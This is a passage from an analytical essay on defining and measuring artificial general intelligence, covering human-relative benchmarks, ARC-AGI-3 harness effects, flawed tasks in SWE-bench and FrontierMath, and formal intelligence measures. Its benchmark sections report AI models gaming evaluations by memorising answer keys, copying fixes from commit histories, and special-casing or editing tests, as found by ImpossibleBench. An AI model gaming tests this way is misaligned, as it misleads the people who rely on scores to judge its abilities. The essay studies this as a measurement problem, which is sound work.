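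The combined abilities of all humans are a more modest target. People have done only finitely many things, and a machine might learn to do all those that don't depend on private information. A machine may therefore be able to meet a definition based on all humans together, even though every individual human fails it.

### Percentiles and the well-educated adult

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several human standards instead of choosing one. Their *Levels of AGI* ranked systems by how well they performed and how wide a range of tasks they could do. A "Competent" system had to do at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "Expert" system had to reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" system had to reach the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system had to outperform everyone.

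They put the language models of the time at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". According to Aguilera Briones, "Competent AGI" best matched earlier ideas of AGI, and they found that no public system had reached it. The percentiles make the comparison explicit, but they require skilled people to rank, so a task that nobody can do has no median performer.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose a single standard. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They explicitly do not mean the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults, and they leave out physical abilities. To turn the definition into a test, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. Their test covers ten broad abilities,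 each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. They published these scores in October 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
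| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

A pass mark of 100% brings back the "all tasks" rule, and a well-educated adult might not meet it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that such adults frequently have, but perhaps few have all of them. If a test covered 50 unrelated abilities and 90% of adults had each one, only about 0.5% of adults would have all 50. Real abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher but could still be small. The sample questions cover topics such as the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. The test also includes synthesising short videos, which few adults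 can do without a camera or a computer.

Whether the machine may use tools is more controversial. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test underlying abilities, so they try to exclude strategies that use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. For long-term memory, they don't let a system rely on external search tools. Suppose a future system ran an office competently for years by searching a record of everything it had done, but could not store memories in any other way. It would score zero for memory storage and at most 90% overall, so it would not count as AGI. People also rely on diaries and address books, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

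It is also hard to say what counts as a workaround. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses their skill with text to make up for weaker reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that could do this. Banning one form of note-taking but not another needs a justification, particularly if the search tool is part of the system.

They could reply that a stored record is an unreliable substitute for memory, because a search may miss something relevant that a person would have remembered. If so, an examiner can set tasks on which the substitute fails. A system that also succeeds on those tasks would have the ability that matters in practice, even if its memory works differently from ours.

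### When the easy tasks run out

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI by comparison with people rather than by a fixed list of tasks. According to its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AGI must be able to learn every skill that people can, just as efficiently. Each version of the benchmark is supposed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and a harder version follows when AI catches up. François Chollet, who created the series, wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI is here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

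This account excludes tasks that no human can do, and it doesn't depend on a single test that developers can prepare for. But it can only show that AGI has not arrived, by identifying at least one task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for a machine. If nobody can think of such a task, the machine may have matched people, or there may be a task that the test designers haven't thought of.

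The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games, called environments, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. To check that people can win, the foundation had about ten members of the public try each environment for the first time. It kept an environment only if at least two of them completed every level, and it returned the others to their designers. To rule out success by luck, it also required that a million random moves not beat any level after the introductory one.

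Two independent wins are good evidence that an environment is solvable, but not that it is easy. If only one person in ten could solve an environment, at least two of ten testers would still solve it about 26% of the time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public environments. In one, all ten testers succeeded, but in another only two of 14 did. Across all the environments, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42%.

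The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore applies to the testers as a group. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants got through about nine environments, so nobody knows whether any one person could solve all 135. In the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, each task had been solved by at least two people, but the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

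### Dividing by a human score

ARC-AGI-3 counts players' moves to measure how quickly they learn. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the machine takes *a* moves, the machine's score is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap so that one unusually short solution can't inflate the total. A machine that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

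If no human finishes a level, *h* has no value and the score is undefined. The same problem arises whenever a test divides a machine's score by a human score of zero. Very low human scores are nearly as troublesome. Suppose a machine does half as well as people on nine tasks, but scores 30% on a tenth task where people average 1%. Its ratios are 0.5 on each of the nine tasks and 30 on the tenth, for an average of 3.45. The machine appears more than three times as good as people, although it is worse on nine of the ten tasks.

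ARC avoids both problems by discarding environments that too few people can solve and by capping scores. But this means a machine gets no credit for solving tasks that people cannot.

ARC originally used the second-best player's number of moves on each level as the human baseline. It switched to the median after discovering that, on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution. This is a mild trap, since the player can still win but can't get back the wasted moves. The median is still a demanding baseline because it covers only players who completed the level. In one public environment, only two of the 12 people who tried it reached the end, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two.

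In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That is too harsh a criticism of the solvability check, since people did finish every environment. But 100% is not an ordinary person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public environments.

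### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the new model. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information the model retains between moves.

With ARC's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC ran both at several settings for how much reasoning the model does:

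| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model's 99.9% score shows it has reached the benchmark's ceiling. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system earned that score, whereas OpenAI is selling a model. TNW adds that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

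In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI had criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and deleting the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public environments rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC's own runs with Astra also showed that the harness had a large effect.

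ARC has good reason to be wary of harnesses. In its early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. That harness contained human insight into particular games, whereas the settings in the Provider Adapter are general features that OpenAI also uses in its own products. Astra scored 99.9% across the 55 games that ARC keeps for testing commercial models.

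The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer on memory, because human players had no notepad but could remember why they had made their previous moves. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The result also depends on which humans we compare against. Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester. The two figures come from different sets of games, but Astra played private games that were also harder for people, so the average tester would probably have scored below 48% on them. Astra seems to beat the typical tester with either harness, but it comes close to the full human baseline only with the adapter.

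ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Most people would find such tasks very hard. If the next benchmark requires them, a machine could fail it while still doing as well as an ordinary person, and the benchmark would no longer fit Chollet's account.

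### Are people general?

Human-relative definitions assume that people are a good example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejected this assumption on a podcast in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He said people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

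Yampolskiy quotes an earlier thought experiment of LeCun's. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon implanted a device in an infant that scrambled the order of these fibres, always in the same way, LeCun thinks the child would never learn to see as well as other people. No information would be lost, but the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A learning program that did not rely on this would do equally well with scrambled and unscrambled images, though it would probably learn more slowly from the unscrambled ones than a normal child would.

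Yampolskiy also quotes an example from Chollet. People are quite good at finding short round trips in the travelling salesman problem, but when they have to find the *longest* trip, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining city. The two problems are stated almost identically, but only the first resembles something our ancestors needed to do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains are approximate Turing machines, which could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

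Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, continue the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They reply that with realistic limits on time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, seems good at chess only because we compare him with other people. They conclude that a definition based on human abilities is inconsistent if it calls those abilities general, and that a definition covering every computable task is not feasible.

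Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time and memory isn't enough to establish general intelligence. Levin search also solves a huge range of problems if time is unlimited, and we wouldn't call it intelligent for that. But Goldfeder and colleagues' standard for generality is too strict. Every physical machine can handle only a tiny share of all possible functions, so nothing could meet it. In ordinary English, something can be general and still have limits. A hospital that treats many kinds of illness is called general even though it doesn't treat animals.

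Their criticism is stronger against the claim that human-relative tests measure *all* of a machine's generality. Two machines might both match people on every human task, but only one could also learn from scrambled images. A test that includes only tasks people can do would give them the same score.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do and can also fill gaps where humans are incapable. No person exceeds other humans at everything important, so this works as a goal for machines but not as a definition of human intelligence. In those gaps, there is no human score to compare a machine with. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks, which needs no human baseline, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

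## What do faulty and unsolved questions do to benchmark scores?

Even a benchmark made up entirely of tasks that people have already done can contain faulty questions, where correct solutions are marked wrong. If a share *f* of the questions is faulty, an honest solver can score at most 1 − *f*.

Faulty questions can distort benchmark results more than impossible ones, which lower every system's score by the same amount. A system can get the points for a faulty question if it has seen the answer key, happens to match it or tampers with the scoring. Suppose 16 of 100 questions are faulty. One system answers 80 of the 84 sound questions correctly and scores 80. Another answers only 70 of them correctly but has memorised the expected answers to 13 faulty ones, so it scores 83 and comes first. A score above 84 would have been a sign that something was wrong, but a system could reach 83 on the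 sound questions alone.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI model can repair real software. Each task comes from one of 12 open-source projects and uses a problem that somebody reported and a programmer later fixed. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix. Its own fix must pass tests that it isn't shown. Some were written to check the programmer's fix, and others check that the rest of the software still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, and it published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified.

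Two years later, the company gave up on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task doesn't require | 35.5% | 49 |
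| Tests check for features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| **Total** | **59.4%** | **82** |

In one task, the programmer must make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it takes. The tests try to import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the task, so a programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another task, the original programmer fixed three faults at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

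If no honest solver can pass the 82 flawed tasks, 418 of the 500 remain and the ceiling is 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit in February 2026. Although this was below the ceiling, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was probably added around version 4.1 of the software.

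OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies and check what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID number. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they easily end up in training data.

This makes even a score below the ceiling hard to interpret. A system that scores 80.9% has solved about 97% of the sound tasks if it passed no flawed ones, but only about 89% if 31 of its passes came from flawed tasks.

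An Anthropic model has since reached 93.9%, about ten points above the ceiling. That is roughly 470 tasks, so even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of these passes could be lucky matches, since a model that follows a project's naming habits might well choose `get_annotation`. If an honest solver had a 20% chance of such a match on each flawed task, its expected score would be at most 86.9%. Luck alone would explain 93.9% only if that chance were about 63%. Memory seems a likelier explanation for many of the passes, but we can't tell it apart from luck or deliberate cheating by the score alone.

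The calculation treats every flawed task as impossible to pass honestly, but OpenAI's engineers described them as "extremely difficult or impossible". It also doesn't account for flaws in the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so the audit would miss a flawed task that o3 passed every time because it had memorized the answer. If one in ten of the unaudited tasks had an equally serious flaw, the ceiling would drop to about 76%.

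A less thorough review would have given a much higher ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. That would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, and a score of 93.9% would give little cause for concern. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the advice in July after auditing that benchmark too. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

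According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 broken. Five engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 broken.

Subtracting all the broken tasks gives ceilings of 72.6% and 65.9%, well below the best score. But some of the tasks are broken in the other direction, because their tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. An honest solver can pass those too, so they don't lower the ceiling:

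| Reviewers | Broken | Broken mainly by lenient tests | Ceiling for an honest solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and researcher | 27.4% | 4.1% | 76.7% |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 9.4% | 75.3% |

The best score, 80.3%, is still four or five points higher than a model would get by solving every sound or lenient task and no others. To reach it, the model would also have had to pass about 15% to 20% of the broken tasks. That is far less than the 63% needed on SWE-bench Verified, and good guesses about what the tests check for might be enough. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. That implies a ceiling between 76% and 85%, so 80.3% may not exceed it.

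The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports more direct evidence of cheating. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every change to the code. Epoch AI prevents this in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the original report and cutting off internet access.

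Lenient tests also mean that a model may pass honestly with a fix that isn't good enough to use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes by five AI models, the newest of them GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not add many of the passing fixes to the official version of the code. A definition of general intelligence based on these tests could therefore exclude a system that fixes bugs properly and admit one whose work the maintainers would reject.

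### Errors in FrontierMath

Most of the questions in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, are private. A specialist may need hours or days to solve one. The answer is typically a large integer or a complicated expression, so a guess has almost no chance of being right. For the same reason, a correct solution has almost no chance of matching a wrong answer key.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) estimated how many of the benchmark's problems the models of the time could ever solve. It combined 127 runs, including 32 by GPT-5, and found that 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. New runs were adding fewer and fewer problems, so Epoch estimated that the total would never pass 70%, however many times the models were run. It had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were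 faulty. Allowing for 10%, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was sound but probably too hard for these models.

The real number of errors was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had contained errors.

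This changes what the 2025 estimate means. If a third of the 290 problems had fatal errors and no model had received credit for any of them, the models had already solved about 85% of the sound ones. The true share may be lower, since a model could have received credit for a faulty problem by making the same mistake as its author. Even so, errors in the answer key probably caused some of the models' apparent failures.

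Correcting the errors raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. That is what we would expect if the faulty problems had been impossible for every model. It is a less likely result on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where the expected answers are public and a model can memorise them. (FrontierMath is not equally private for everyone, though. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.)

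A single error can still matter in a small test. Tier 4, the hardest part of the old version, had 48 private problems, each worth 2.1 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. The first fixed an error in the grading program, and regrading the old answers gave credit to five OpenAI entries. The second fixed a misstated problem. Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10%, and only two solved it. The two errors had therefore obscured real differences between models. Epoch also found a misstated problem among its public examples, which several models had answered correctly as printed.

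### Tasks that are impossible on purpose

Examiners can catch cheating with questions they know are impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters coding tasks so that a model can pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest programmer would follow the instructions, fail the test and point out the conflict. A model that passes must have cheated, for example by writing a special case for 2 + 2 or changing the test.

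On an ordinary benchmark, a high score may reflect a mixture of skill, luck and cheating. On *ImpossibleBench*, an honest solver can't pass any task, so every pass counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* found that leading models cheated frequently and that stronger models generally cheated more. It is therefore risky to attribute a high score on a faulty benchmark to skill just because the model is known to be good. A strong model may be better both at solving the sound tasks and at getting around the faulty ones.

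Once cheating is common, the examiner needs a rule for scoring it. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the rule for scoring cheating.

A made-up example shows how much the rule for counting cheating can matter. Suppose that on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds without cheating in 40% of its runs, cheats in 20% and fails in 40%. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the examiner throws out the runs with cheating. So the time horizon is longer than these tasks under the first rule, shorter under the second and equal to their length under the third. If success rates decline slowly as tasks get longer, the three estimates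 can be far apart.

Counting cheating as success is hard to justify, but there are arguments for each of the other two rules. A fake solution is useless to a customer, which is a reason to count it as a failure. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. If a definition of AGI required a time horizon of one 40-hour working week, Sol would meet the definition with an estimate of 71 hours but not with one of 11.3 hours.

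### Problems that nobody has solved

With enough work, an examiner can find and correct a faulty question. An open problem in mathematics is harder to deal with, because nobody knows whether it has a solution that a system could find.

Epoch AI's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check. Most of them ask for an object with certain properties, such as a network or a set of numbers. A program can confirm that a proposed object has those properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. If none exists, a model can't get the point, even if it proves that. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40% are unsolvable. The highest possible score is therefore probably between 60% and 90%, which is too wide a range to set a sensible pass mark.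 Epoch does not report percentage scores for this collection, and it removes each problem once somebody solves it.

A newer benchmark reduces the difficulty by accepting either a proof or a disproof of each conjecture. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write its argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

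The first conjecture on the list concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked in 1931 how small the largest number in such a set can be. Doubling each time gives a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a set of *n* numbers, and he conjectured that no construction could improve on this by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture, so the task would have been impossible if the benchmark had accepted only proofs.

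Some of the 68 tasks may be impossible. A conjecture can be independent of Lean's axioms, meaning that no one can prove or disprove it from them. Adamczewski and Bloom mention this possibility for the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours we need to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, if there is an unambiguous answer, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

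Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. Astra also disproved the sum conjecture, but at $405 it was over the budget, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The budget overrun happened because Astra's prices weren't public yet and the software calculated its costs at roughly half the real rate. With that solution included, Astra's score would have been 4%.

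They also let Astra try again with larger budgets and other settings. It solved five of the conjectures at least once, two of them in only one attempt out of three. It made another 172 attempts at 56 of the others without solving any. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had solutions. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. At least 12 of the conjectures that Astra had failed to solve in every attempt were therefore solvable, so its failures did not show that a conjecture was unsolvable or far beyond the reach of current systems.

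A model may fail on this benchmark because the conjecture is independent of the axioms, the budget is too small, or the model is not good enough at mathematics. It may also have found a correct argument but failed to translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model produced an 18-page solution. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known result that the original solution could cite.

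A success is much easier to interpret. It shows that the task was possible and that the model did it within the budget, as long as the Lean version states the conjecture correctly. Epoch had AI write 18 of the 68 statements. Bloom checked them, but when Epoch announced the benchmark, it warned that errors might remain and said it was looking for further expert review. If a statement is wrong, a model might solve an easier problem than the one Erdős posed.

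Seventeen of the 68 conjectures have now been solved, so between 17 and 68 are solvable in principle. Astra's two successes in the official run are therefore between 3% and 12% of the solvable ones. Each new solution by anyone lowers the 12% figure, but finding the exact share requires settling whether each remaining conjecture has a proof or disproof.

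## How can a definition avoid being impossible or trivial?

An author who can't find out which tasks are solvable can still change other parts of a definition. Researchers have tried changing the resources a system may use, the kinds of task that count, how they are weighted, and how an answer earns credit.

### Limiting knowledge and resources

Levin search and AIXI succeed in theory because their computing time is unlimited. As early as 1976, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described general intelligent action as behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its surroundings "within some limits of speed and complexity". Wang makes scarcity central by defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

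According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the scarcity means that a real system has hardware with limited storage and speed, doesn't fully control its environment, and can't predict when a new goal will arise or how urgent it will be. Unlike AIXI, a doctor in an emergency department works under all these conditions.

Wang's definition is neither impossible nor trivial to meet. It doesn't require any particular task, so an impossible task can't disqualify a system. It excludes Block's table of conversations, which is never short of knowledge, and a program that does nothing, which doesn't adapt.

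This makes Wang's definition less exact, and exactness is one of his own four criteria. A spam filter that learns from its user's corrections on an old laptop adapts, in a modest way, with too little knowledge and too few resources. The definition doesn't let us determine whether the filter is more or less intelligent than a crow. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how we talk about animals and human experts. We call a surgeon an expert because her operations go well, not only because she keeps learning. But including success in the definition requires someone to choose the tasks.

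### Putting a price on time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, deal with time by changing the measure of complexity. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the shortest program that produces something. Levin's alternative, called Kt, also charges for running time:

Kt(*x*) = min {*l*(*p*) + log *t*(*p*)}, over all programs *p* that output *x*.

Here *l*(*p*) is the program's length in bits and *t*(*p*) is the number of steps it takes. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the time adds one bit.

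Suppose only two programs print a certain string. One has 100 bits and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and the other has 120 bits and takes 2¹⁰ steps, or 1,024. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is 100, the length of the shorter program. Under Levin's rule, the first program scores 100 + 40 = 140 and the second scores 120 + 10 = 130, so the string's Kt is 130, the score of the longer but faster program.

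Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. Suppose we have a program whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is 130. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than 130 bits and finish in fewer than 2¹³⁰ steps. That leaves finitely many programs to try, each for a limited time, so the search would end, though it would take far too long in practice.

However, Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, so extra time raises it very little. Running for a year instead of 30 seconds adds only about 20 bits, the equivalent of two and a half characters of text. So Kt can grade the difficulty of tasks, but it can't replace a deadline.

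In the late 1990s, Hernández-Orallo used Kt to grade letter series for an intelligence test called the C-test. The series *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*, has a complexity of 9. The series *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, which continues with *g*, has a complexity of 12. It alternates between the alphabet read backwards from *a* and every second letter read forwards. The test used only series whose simplest explanation had no alternative of similar complexity. This makes it much harder to defend an unusual answer, such as continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58.

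People's results on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. Sanghi and Dowe's small program then did well on IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accepted that this confirmed important limitations of the C-test too. A narrow program can do well on a test if all the questions are of one kind, even when their difficulty is measured exactly.

### Excluding environments that ignore the agent

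Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a broader test, in which the examinee acts and receives rewards instead of completing series. It should work for people, apes and programs at any level of intelligence or speed. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The difficulty adapts to how well the examinee is doing.

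If such a test drew environments at random with the weights of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, it would draw the same few again and again. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the 16 or so simplest environments could have about 95% of the weight. Many simple environments would also be useless for telling agents apart, because they give the same rewards whatever the agent does.

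They therefore require environments to be *reward-sensitive*. An environment is reward-sensitive over *n* actions if, after any sequence of actions, the agent still has two continuations of equal length, at most *n* actions long, that lead to different total rewards. This rules out the "heaven" and "hell" of Leike and Hutter's proofs. It also rules out the building with two locking doors, because nothing the visitor does after choosing a door affects the reward.

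Suppose we put a lever behind each door. Pulling it earns 1 per turn behind the good door and 0.1 behind the bad one, and not pulling it earns nothing. The building is now reward-sensitive, because the visitor's actions always matter. But a newcomer still can't be sure of choosing the good door, and one who chooses the bad door loses nine tenths of the available reward forever.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe deliberately allow environments in which an agent may be unable to recover from a mistake. Much research on reinforcement learning requires that recovery always be possible, but they point out that it isn't in many real environments. They also expect agents that can always recover to become greedier and less reflective.

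The rule also excludes some ordinary tasks. Draughts isn't reward-sensitive, because a player can reach a position in which every move loses to a capable opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing after 45 moves earns more than losing after 25. That would satisfy the rule, but it would reward players for prolonging hopeless games, which we don't usually count as playing draughts well.

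Their second condition is that environments be *balanced*. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0. This prevents an agent from getting credit merely for landing in a generous environment. In one of their examples, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty, and presses one of three buttons. It earns 1 for choosing the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's and 0 for the empty one. The balls appear in one of four equally likely arrangements:

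| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always choose the cell with the white ball | 1 |
| Always press button 1 | 0.5 |
| Always press button 2 | −0.25 |
| Always press button 3 | −0.25 |
| Press buttons at random | 0 |

The robot that always presses button 1 does quite well without looking at the balls, since the white ball is in the first cell in two of the four arrangements. Balance therefore doesn't stop a fixed habit from succeeding in a single environment. The habit is useless only across a sample of environments that don't favour the same button.

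Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also adapt Kt to interactive tests. They define an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time over a set number of turns. If an environment has a 60-bit program and its slowest response takes about a million steps, its complexity is 80. Slow environments therefore get less weight, so a test subject is unlikely to wait hours for a reward.

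Unlike the universal measure, a test of this kind is finite and computable. The examiner still has to pick a reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that this choice matters less as the numbers of environments and turns increase, but an examiner with only a few hours can't increase them very far.

### Twenty people against a simple program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They compared the participants' performance with that of Q-learning, a standard method that continually updates its estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation.

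Each participant did seven exercises. In each one, the participant moved around a set of connected cells, three in the first exercise and nine in the last, along with two characters called Good and Evil. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. Each character repeated a fixed pattern of moves. Participants could see everything, but nobody told them which character was which. The exercises lasted 20 to 80 moves each, 350 in total, so that a person could finish in about 20 minutes.

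Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was small, but the test statistic that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues report implies a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. People could therefore have been ahead by at most about 0.05, which rules out a large human advantage in these exercises.

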